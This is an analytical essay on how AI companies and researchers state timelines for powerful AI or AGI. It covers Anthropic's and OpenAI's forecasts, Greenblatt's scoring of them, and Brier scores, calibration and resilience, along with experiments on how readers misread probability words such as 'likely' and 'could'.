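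Other people have retold the same sentence with both more and less confidence than the original. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* adds that it could take much longer, which keeps both halves of what Amodei wrote. Glenn Lockwood writes in his online notes on AI that Amodei stated he "expects superintelligence" as early as 2026, which changes both the verb and the milestone. In December 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* described him as suggesting in that essay that we "weren't anywhere near" AGI. When the next essay came out, Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years", which is accurate but gives only the early end of his range. These few examples can't show how often readers misread such forecasts. But careless journalism is not the whole explanation, because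 Anthropic's own staff turned "could come as early as" into "we expect". The original sentence didn't state how likely the early date was, so everyone who repeated it had to supply their own interpretation.

### Greenblatt's testable version

To find out whether Anthropic was right, someone has to decide what would count. Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

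- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the scientific research work that people can do remotely, within any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if it were obvious at the start of July 2027 that AIs could do none of these. This allows extra time, since he reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year. The conditions concern what AI can do, so AI could meet them before it takes over many jobs, because there might not be enough computing power to automate everything at once. A company could also keep such a system to itself for a while, though he expects that strong public evidence would soon follow.

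In late 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, mainly because meeting that date would require progress far above the trends at the time. He thought such progress would probably take a kind of breakthrough that happens in AI about once a decade. He may have changed his estimate since. But he considers powerful AI more likely than not within ten years, and calls even a 6% chance by early 2027 "very concerning".

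Anthropic had given no probability to set against his 6%, so Greenblatt assumed that it meant about 50%. With both numbers, one can work out how much the outcome should change anybody's mind. Take a reader who finds the two views equally credible, so that the odds between them are 1 to 1. When the deadline passes, she multiplies those odds by the probability that Anthropic gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability that Greenblatt gave to it. If powerful AI has not arrived, Anthropic had given that outcome 50% and Greenblatt 94%:

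0.50 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.53.

Her odds on Anthropic's view fall to 0.53 to 1, which takes her confidence in it from 50% to about 35%. If powerful AI has arrived, the factor is

0.50 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 8.3,

and her confidence in Anthropic's view rises to about 89%.

A miss counts for little because both forecasters thought one was quite likely. An arrival would be much stronger evidence, because it would be a real surprise on Greenblatt's view and no surprise on Anthropic's. If the two sides made a series of unrelated predictions at these odds, it would take four misses to outweigh one hit. Greenblatt accepts this point, though it weakens his own case, and says that people should not change their minds too much over this prediction alone.

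All of this depends on the 50%, which is his assumption. The same sum with other values gives quite different answers:

| Probability Anthropic meant | Factor if powerful AI is not there in time | Confidence in Anthropic's view after a miss | Factor if it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 44% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 35% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 18% | 13.3 |

If the forecast proves wrong, that should count heavily against Anthropic's judgement if "we expect" meant an 80% probability, but very little if it meant 25%. Without the number, nobody can tell which was meant, and supporters and critics can each choose the reading they prefer. Anthropic could also choose after the event, without being dishonest, because it published both "we expect" and "could emerge as soon as" in the same month.

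### Earlier checks, and the position in December 2026

A prediction with a distant deadline takes a long time to test, so Greenblatt looked for predictions that would come due sooner. In March 2025, Amodei had said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt's understanding in late 2025 was that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he called the situation complicated. Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers.

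Amodei and Greenblatt may both be right, because the prediction didn't specify whose code. They also agree that the share of code is a poor measure. Amodei calls it "a very weak criterion" and complains that people took him to be predicting that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40%, even though it was probably writing most of their code. The passing of the date therefore settled very little, because the prediction wasn't clearly defined, and adding a probability wouldn't have fixed that.

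Greenblatt knew of no other predictions by Anthropic for early 2026, so he constructed some on its behalf. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027. On this schedule, AI makes research engineers nearly three times as fast by June 2026 and can do virtually all of their work by December. Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look more like the schedule's entry for March 2026, with engineers working 1.8 times as fast and AIs completing a day's engineering task more often than not. Even if everything went to schedule through June, he would raise his 6% only to about 15%. These checkpoints were a sensible idea, but Anthropic never endorsed them, so if it misses them it can fairly answer that it had a different schedule in mind.

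At the start of December 2026, the forecast was unresolved. CBS News' October article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes AI that builds its own successors as something that does not exist yet. Such AI is close to the first item on Greenblatt's list, and his deadline was seven months away. The sentence beginning "we expect" was still on Anthropic's website in late November.

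Amodei restated his view in different terms in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if AI's scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer", "we are likely to get" powerful AI. The scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI improves as developers use more computing power. A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, so most of this period falls after his earlier window. The forecast is also now conditional. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the laws hold for that long, and that "likely" means 70%. Then the chance of getting powerful AI in this way is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and a reader who remembers only "likely" will overestimate it. He may well think the condition is almost certain, since he stresses that over a decade of evidence supports the laws, but he does not give a figure for it in that sentence.

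### OpenAI's goals for automated research

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might fail to meet these goals. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that OpenAI was taking the "somewhat unusual step" of sharing its internal goals, and that "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. Redwood Research's post quotes Pachocki, and Greenblatt says in it that it is unclear how much of this is prediction and how much is ambition.

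Because March 2028 is a goal rather than a forecast, OpenAI can organise its work around it whether it gives that date a 30% or a 70% chance, and missing it would not be a forecasting error. Altman's warning implies only that OpenAI is not certain of meeting the date. A goal also changes what people do. OpenAI can move staff and computing power towards the target and decide what counts as reaching it, whereas a forecaster at another organisation has no influence on the date.

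The goals are still some evidence about timing. Pachocki said that the company makes its plans "anticipating this progress", so there is presumably a forecast behind them, and a company would be foolish to plan around a date it thought impossible. Seeing that forecast alongside the goals would help outsiders. Greenblatt says that his arguments against Anthropic's date mostly apply to the March 2028 date as well.

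In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal, although the system still needed human help. That help doesn't contradict the claim, because human interns need supervision too. But "intern" is so vague that outsiders would have had trouble showing that OpenAI had missed the goal, and OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. Meeting it is evidence that OpenAI can carry out a plan it has announced, but can't show that OpenAI's forecasts are calibrated, because OpenAI never said how likely it thought success was.

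"Automated researcher" seems easier to check, because it suggests a system that doesn't need supervision. OpenAI could make it a fair test by publishing, before March 2028, a list of what the system must do and how much human help it may have. It could reasonably model the list on Greenblatt's first condition for powerful AI, which requires AI research with virtually no human help and at human speed or faster.

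### The September 2026 paper and Clark's lecture

Also in September 2026, a group that included Pachocki, Clark and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They are guarded about dates, writing that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take people months.

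Publishing an extrapolation, like publishing the output of a timeline model, doesn't show how strongly people believe it, and the signatories may differ on that. Joint papers tend to use wording of this kind because everyone involved has to accept it. Readers should therefore not count each famous signatory as a separate forecast of 2028. The date and OpenAI's goal of March 2028, only a few months earlier, are also not independent, because Pachocki contributed to both.

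Clark was far less guarded in a lecture at the 2026 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he said of the technological singularity, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun." He then dropped the "I believe" and said, "The singularity is here." The term usually means a point after which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, and there is no agreed test for whether it has begun.

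According to the article, Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme scenario in which US output could reach roughly $44 trillion by 2030, up from about $31 trillion now. The headline presents this as Clark's forecast, although the article below it does call the scenario extreme. The headline was right about the singularity, because Clark did say that. He also put his name to a careful paper, but the press can hardly be blamed for quoting his speech.

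### Commercial incentives

Anthropic made large promises as it went public in late 2026. In a video for investors released on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". According to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*, the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

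The promise about diseases also implies a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The Decoder reported in 2024 that Amodei expected the great medical advances 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists. For these diseases to be gone before the end of 2036, powerful AI would have to arrive by about 2031 if the advances take five years, and almost immediately if they take ten. An investor who accepts the medical promise, which is hedged only with "I think", is therefore also accepting an early date for powerful AI.

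In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before the sale, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company in that position benefits if investors believe that powerful AI is near. Anthropic also had something to gain in March 2025, when it was asking the government for tighter export controls on chips and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests seem more urgent if powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

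None of this shows that Anthropic distorted its dates. Amodei first named 2026 two years before the share sale, and he has warned about the technology's dangers at least as insistently as he has promoted it. CBS News counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly list many risks. They have legal reasons to include cautionary language, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how worried they are. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger.

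Spending is in some ways better evidence of what a company believes than its public statements are. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if he expected a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei answered that if you order data centres for the wrong year, "that can be ruinous". He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year on the assumption that its revenue would grow tenfold annually, and revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Most of his doubt was about how long customers would take to pay for powerful AI once it existed, which he thought could be one year, two, or at a stretch five. But he also said the country of geniuses might come in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. Anthropic was therefore buying for a range of dates while its website gave investors and officials a single narrow one. This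 caution shows that Amodei had thought about the later dates in some detail, but not that he doubts the early one, since a sensible company would hedge even a 70% chance if being wrong could bankrupt it.

### The companies' case for publishing dates

The companies have a reasonable case for publishing their expectations. Pachocki presented OpenAI's goals as a matter of transparency, and outsiders do learn what a leading laboratory is planning for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that a government that waits until the effects of AI are obvious will be too late, because Congress can take several years to act and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. He concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that nobody can predict the future with complete confidence, but says that "we have to do the best we can to plan anyway". Greenblatt, despite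 his criticism, gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions. As far as he knew in late 2025, it was the only AI company with an official timeline.

Officials planning for powerful AI need to know how likely the early date is. A 10% chance that it arrives within two years might justify drafting emergency powers, while a 60% chance might justify using them. Greenblatt also wanted more precise definitions and some predictions that could be checked sooner. Anthropic could easily supply most of this. Amodei gave Patel a 50% range and a 90% date without preparation, and the company could put both on the web page where it still says "we expect".

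## How a best guess differs from a calibrated forecast

Amodei told Patel that powerful AI had a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, a forecast that others can eventually score. They cannot score "we expect" or "If I had to pick a year, I'd say 2028" because neither gives a probability. Meteorologists worked out how to score probabilities more than seventy years ago, and people who forecast AI now use the same methods.

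### Calibration and resolution

Calibration describes a forecaster's whole record. It depends on what share of the events they gave a 10% chance happened, what share of those they gave a 20% chance happened, and so on. A "calibrated forecast" can therefore only mean a forecast by someone whose record is calibrated, or who is trying to make it so.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same 100 events, of which 40 happen. Ana gives every event a 40% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Ben gives 50 of the events a 10% chance, and 5 of those happen. He gives the other 50 a 70% chance, and 35 of those happen. Ben is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts are much more useful because they do make that distinction, which statisticians call resolution.

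Anyone who knows roughly how often things of a certain kind happen can use Ana's method. A forecaster can also make her ranges very wide to avoid missing, but if her 80% intervals contain the outcome every time, they are too wide, which is also a failure of calibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives the standard advice to make a distribution as sharp as possible subject to calibration. A forecaster should therefore narrow her ranges until narrowing them further would make them miss more often than she says they will.

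### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on a single forecast. Write the stated probability p as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(p − outcome)².

Lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 40%. A forecaster who states 40% scores 0.36 if it happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, so her expected score is

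0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

If she states 95%, she scores almost nothing if the event happens but about 0.90 if it doesn't, and her expected score is

0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.54.

*Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) shows that misstating a probability raises the expected penalty by the square of the misstatement. Here the forecaster has overstated by 0.55, which raises her expected penalty by about 0.30, from 0.24 to 0.54. Understating also raises it, to 0.28 if she states 20% and to 0.40 if she states zero.

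She doesn't know the true chance, but the same calculation works with her own belief in its place, so she expects the best score from stating whatever she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that forecasters could not "game" his score.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules discourage people from reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance. Someone who believed an event was 40% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying zero. She would do best to report 0% for anything she thought less than 50% likely and 100% for anything she thought more than 50% likely, so the rule would reward best guesses and penalize expressions of doubt.

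The average Brier score over many forecasts depends on both calibration and resolution. A third forecaster, Carla, sorts the 100 events exactly as Ben does but exaggerates, saying 0% where he says 10% and 90% where he says 70%.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Share that happened | Miscalibration | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% for all | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
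| Ben | 10% and 70% | 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 0% and 90% | 10% and 70% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between what a forecaster said and how often it happened. Resolution is the average squared distance between how often each of her groups happened and the overall 40%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average score is always

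miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty,

where the uncertainty term is what someone would score by stating the overall average every time, in this case 0.24. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives a simple test from this: a useful forecaster's resolution should be larger than her miscalibration. Carla passes and Ana does not, although Ana is the calibrated one.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, argues that calibration and resolution are both worth having for reasons that don't depend on any scoring rule. But calibration is the easier one to repair. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a remainder called refinement, and on that split Carla's remainder is 0.15, the same as Ben's. Anyone with her record could read her "0%" as 10% and her "90%" as 70% and do as well as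 Ben. Nobody could extract Ben's forecasts from Ana's. (Carla had better hope for the Brier score, though. Another strictly proper rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, uses the logarithm of the probability, and it would give her an infinite penalty because five of her "impossible" events happened.)

A best guess can't be scored this way because it gives no p to put into the formula. The forecaster in section 1 gave 2028 a 20% chance and named it as her best guess. Scoring "2028" as a 100% forecast would give her an expected score of 0.8, instead of 0.16 for an honest "20%", even though she never claimed certainty. One could instead count how often her best guesses come true. Being right one time in five is what she should expect if she gave each guess a 20% chance, but it would indicate severe overconfidence if she gave each one 90%. The count can show whether she picks better answers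 than another forecaster, but not whether she was overconfident, unless her probabilities are also known.

A best-guess year is slightly more informative if it is labelled as a median, since "median 2030" means "50% by 2030". But a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a single median can't count for or against the forecaster. A full distribution can be checked much more thoroughly because it gives a probability that the milestone will have arrived by the end of each year. Each of these probabilities can be scored, and the sum of the scores is called the ranked probability score.

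### One distribution, many true sentences

Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, described in section 1, shows how much an author can shape readers' impressions by choosing which true figures to report. It gives AGI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The most likely year is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In his essay for Forethought, Ord adds that 13% of the probability falls in the US presidential term after next and 24% after that term.

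Someone who holds this view can truthfully say any of the following:

- "The most likely year is 2028."
- "It probably won't happen by the end of 2028."
- "There is an even chance that it will be here by 2030."
- "It will probably happen before the end of the next presidential term."
- "There is a 10% chance that it arrives within about a year."
- "There is a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years."
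- "There is nearly a one in four chance that three presidential terms, counting this one, will pass without it."

"The most likely year is 2028" and "It probably won't happen by the end of 2028" are both consistent with a 27% chance that it happens by then, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Ord worries that government ministers may take a wide range of credible dates as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts think that outcome is credible too.

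True statements about a forecast can mislead readers in different ways, and the Brier score, where lower is better, gives a rough measure of the damage. Suppose a reader hears "The most likely year is 2028" and becomes 90% sure that the milestone will arrive by the end of that year. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, her expected score is 0.59. A reader who hears "It probably won't happen" and treats the probability as zero has an expected score of 0.27. A reader who hears "27% by the end of 2028" and believes it has an expected score of 0.20.

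The distribution is out of date. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project had moved to earlier dates by late 2026, after a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

### Why detail lowers probability

Each step added to a scenario lowers its probability, as section 1 showed, even if every step is convincing. For example, a scenario might have five steps: AI automates coding, AI then automates research, a rival country steals the model, the company notices warning signs, and the company carries on anyway. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 33%.

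The probability of each step in a forecast should assume that the earlier steps have happened. A rival may be unlikely to steal a mediocre model but very likely to steal one that has automated coding. If the chance of theft is 30% on its own but 80% once coding is automated, the number to multiply is 80%. Critics who multiply the stand-alone chances of connected steps will make almost any scenario look absurdly unlikely.

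People can also mistake the probability of a scenario for the probability that AGI arrives in the year it gives. If a scenario has twenty steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the full scenario has about a 1% chance of happening, but AGI could arrive in the same year by many other routes. An outcome is at least as likely as any scenario that ends in it, and may be far more likely. In experiments, many people make the reverse mistake and rate a detailed story as more likely than a statement of just part of it.

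Lifland gave AXRP an example from *AI 2027*. The authors had to say what goals their fictional AIs would develop, and he recalls giving the version they chose perhaps a 10 or 20% chance, because any specific answer would have been unlikely. He also described a less obvious problem. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who always writes down the likeliest event will leave it out every month. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is

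1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

A story in which only likely things happen each month is itself slightly unlikely, and calmer than the future will probably be. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few strange events, although he recognised that each one would have given critics something to attack. A scenario may therefore have to include events that its author does not expect in order to be realistic overall.

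### Model outputs and final forecasts

In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the two variants of his group's model gave 2027 and 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, his date was later because the model might be muddled, have a poor framework, or leave out something important. He also put some weight on other rough methods, which generally gave later dates.

The arithmetic of such an adjustment is simple. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a milestone by the end of 2028. Its builder thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is roughly right, and that if it is wrong, the chance of the milestone by that date is only 20%. Her final probability is

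0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%,

so her median must be later than the model's. Running the simulation a million more times would make the 50% more exact without telling her anything about the 60%, which is a judgement about the model that she has to make from outside it.

People who share a model can adjust it in opposite directions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive to the original method, which relied on the length of task that AI can complete. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, and this agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident than the model. Halstead thought the model was too confident about January 2030, and also lowered its probability of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

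Halstead's caution seems more justified. Agreement between methods is evidence only to the extent that the methods could have disagreed, and here the same three people supplied the estimates for all of them and fed those estimates into the same larger model. The AI Futures Project says its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers, though they tried not to look at the results first.

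Outside criticism can also be a reason to adjust a model's forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can manage in practice. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or the usual extrapolations implied. A few months of growth at one company is too little evidence to discard a model, but a forecaster who finds the criticism persuasive should adjust her final probabilities now, even if she doesn't know how to build it into the model.

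### Forecasts with a condition attached

Because the AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, Halstead's 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 applies only to a world where no government or agreement between companies slows things down. To get the probability for the actual world, a reader has to add her own view of politics. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by that date to 20%. Her figure is then

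0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%.

Halstead could keep his 60% even if he became certain a slowdown was coming, because a slowdown would change only how likely his condition is to hold.

The group thinks conditional forecasts are more informative than guesses about how likely various slowdowns are. This seems right for officials deciding whether to slow AI down, since they need to know what will happen if they don't. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that an official learns little from an ordinary forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, about whether anything she does would change it. They recommend asking how timelines would differ under different policies.

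Governments are most likely to restrict AI when it is already advancing alarmingly fast. The chance of early AGI could therefore be higher given that restrictions pass than given that they don't, even if the restrictions cause delay. Anyone asking a forecaster about a policy has to say whether to imagine it imposed on the world as it is now or to imagine the kind of world in which it would pass.

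Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. It is fair to void a forecast if its condition clearly failed, but people could disagree about whether a condition like "as fast as is technically feasible" was met, so the condition needs a definition as much as the milestone does. For example, if a leading company stops training for a month after an accident and the milestone then comes late, the forecaster could argue that the stoppage voided her forecast, while her critics could argue that it was wrong.

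### Events with no precedent

The most serious objection to AGI probabilities is that nobody can check them. No AGI forecasts have resolved, so "27% by the end of 2028" might be no better than a made-up number. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions among the least robust signals, partly because the predictions depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Defenders of AGI probabilities have three main replies.

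Forecasters' records on short-term questions can help readers judge their long-term forecasts. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions about AI that resolve within a year, such as which scores a model will reach on a test. If only 60% of the events she gives a 90% chance happen, readers have good reason to discount a 90% forecast from her about AGI. Such records are good at exposing habitual overconfidence, but a good record is weaker evidence that her long-term forecasts are calibrated, since skill on short-term questions may not transfer.

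Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. But many questions about a single period are a weaker test than they appear, because one trend that runs faster than expected will make hundreds of forecasts wrong together.

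A different reply is that probabilities must at least be coherent, which anyone can check without waiting for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving later or never, which add up to 107%. If she buys a ticket worth $1 if AGI arrives by then for 27 cents, and a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't for 80 cents, she spends $1.07 and collects exactly $1 whatever happens. Forecasts are also incoherent if they make a scenario more likely than the event it ends in, or put the median for AGI earlier than the median for something that AGI includes. But coherence can't show that forecasts are right, because a person could give AGI by the end of 2028 a probability of 1%, 27% or 99% without breaking any rule of probability.

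Betting odds give a probability a meaning even for an event that happens only once. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 27% considers $27 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and would be equally willing to buy or sell at that price. Asking what someone would pay for the ticket is also a quick way to turn a best guess into a forecast. A person who says "2028, if I had to choose" might answer $10 or $80.

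Bets on AGI are hard to arrange. The two sides need to agree on what counts as AGI, the money may be tied up for years, and a believer who expects AI to end the economy or kill everyone has little use for winnings collected afterwards. A sceptic can get round the last problem by paying the believer now and having her repay a larger sum if the agreed date passes without AGI, but he then has to trust her to repay it. A willingness to bet shows that a forecaster believes her forecast, but the forecast may still be wrong.

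Together the replies show that "27% by the end of 2028" is a definite claim, which can conflict with the author's other claims, and that she can lose something by exaggerating it. They don't show that it is calibrated, and nobody is entitled to call an AGI forecast calibrated in the sense that a weather forecaster's 30% can be. The objection doesn't favour later dates, because "AGI won't arrive this decade" has no track record either. Someone who refuses to give a number but plans her career or budget around 2045 is still acting on a probability.

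### Resilience

Two forecasts can have the same probability even though one is much easier to defend. A forecaster might give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and give the same chance of winning to one of two tennis players she has never heard of. Five minutes of reading could move her tennis forecast to 10% or 90%, but no amount of reading would move her coin forecast. A probability that new evidence would barely change, like the one for the coin, is called resilient.

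A forecast's resilience, meaning how little it changes with new evidence or further thought, is different from the width of its distribution. A physicist may be unable to predict to within hours when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet have a distribution that nothing she learns will change. AI timeline forecasts are both wide and changeable. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Forecasts can also change without new evidence. In the LessWrong discussion of that post, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a commenter described how his views compared with theirs, then withdrew the description after looking at his own numbers again, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

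A forecaster shouldn't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. If she is at 30% and thinks next month's evidence is equally likely to push her up or down, a possible rise to 45% must be balanced by a possible fall to 15%. If she expects to be higher on average next month, she should raise her figure today. *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that many of the people who moved to earlier dates after the METR report were "fixing their failure to update previously", since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast their internal work was going.

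More evidence should usually narrow a forecast, but it can also widen it. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. It replied that the data should do so on average, but that the forecasters might become less confident if progress was slower than expected. The remaining probability would then be spread over more distant years, when computing power and research staff grow more slowly and a small difference in the rate of progress shifts the date by more.

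An author can make "this is very speculative" precise by stating the forecast's resilience next to the number: "30% by the end of 2028, though I wouldn't be surprised to be at 15% or 50% a year from now." Someone who has to make an irreversible decision today should still use the 30%, since it is the best figure available. Knowing how much the forecast might move becomes useful if she can postpone the decision, pay for more research, or choose a plan that she can change when the forecast does.

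## Experiments on how readers interpret stated uncertainty

Readers can misunderstand even a carefully stated forecast. Psychologists test this by randomly assigning people to read different wordings of the same estimate. They then ask participants what probability they think the author meant, how much they trust the estimate, or whether they would rely on it. A wording can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, readers may trust a wording that they misunderstand.

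### Probability words

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words official meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these words as intended. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought its authors had in mind. Some volunteers had no guidance, some could click a button to see the official definitions, and the rest saw percentages next to each term.

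| Term | Official meaning | Median reading without percentages in the text | Median reading with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no percentages, the typical reader assigned the same probability to "very unlikely" as to "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the official definitions helped only slightly. Of the readers who could look them up, just 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. Including percentages in the text helped more, but 41% of the best estimates still fell outside the official ranges, compared with 53% without percentages.

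Some of the sentences were hard to follow because half of those with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in "very unlikely that" heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Readers in 24 countries, tested in 17 languages, also took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Giving these readers percentages helped them too.

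Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving by 2028 and calls this "very unlikely". Many readers will take this to mean about a one in three chance. The error also varies between readers. According to reviews that van der Bles and colleagues summarise, each person uses probability words fairly consistently, but one person's "likely" may mean at least 50% and another's at least 75%.

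The event being forecast can also affect how people read a probability word. Budescu's volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", which is vague, than in one about four metres of sea-level rise. The researchers suspect that readers mix up doubt about what counts as the event with doubt about whether it will happen, though they acknowledge that the two events differ in other ways, such as severity. *Verbal probabilities* notes that how serious or memorable the consequences would be affects how readers interpret an ambiguous word. AGI is both vaguely defined and potentially catastrophic, so probability words are poorly suited to forecasts about it.

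### "Could" and "most likely"

People tend to use "can" for extreme outcomes, but listeners take those outcomes to be probable. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) describes predictions of what can happen as extreme "but believed to be probable". In one set of experiments, participants learned that some laptop batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They said that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, which few batteries do. "Possible" has a similar effect. In a related pretest, participants estimated the probability a speaker had in mind when saying it was "possible" that a battery would last three hours, and their average answer was 53%.

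Some listeners may therefore take Amodei's statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" to mean that the date is about as likely as not, despite the words "as early as". Participants in the battery experiments often added a similar phrase, "up to", after "can", but the experiments don't show how much such phrases help.

"Most likely" causes a similar problem, which affects anyone who publishes a modal year. *What is a “likely” amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies with 2,228 people, several based on the cost of a Norwegian road. In one, participants saw a graph of the possible costs, with each bar covering £10 million. They gave the range they thought experts would call "likely" or "most likely", then the probability they thought experts would assign to it. The middle bar held about 15% of the probability and the middle three about 42%. Participants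 gave an average probability of around 70%, and it was much the same whether they chose one bar or five.

Other participants in that study saw no graph and read only that experts thought costs of £90 million to £120 million were "most likely". On average they put the probability at 75%, when it was actually 42%. They had no way of knowing the true figure, and neither does someone who reads only a forecast's most likely year in a headline. The researchers then printed the percentage above each bar of the graph. Of 43 people who picked the middle bar as the "likely" range, only ten gave it the 15 or 16% printed there, and most gave it more than 50%. People with more education or more skill at reading graphs did little better.

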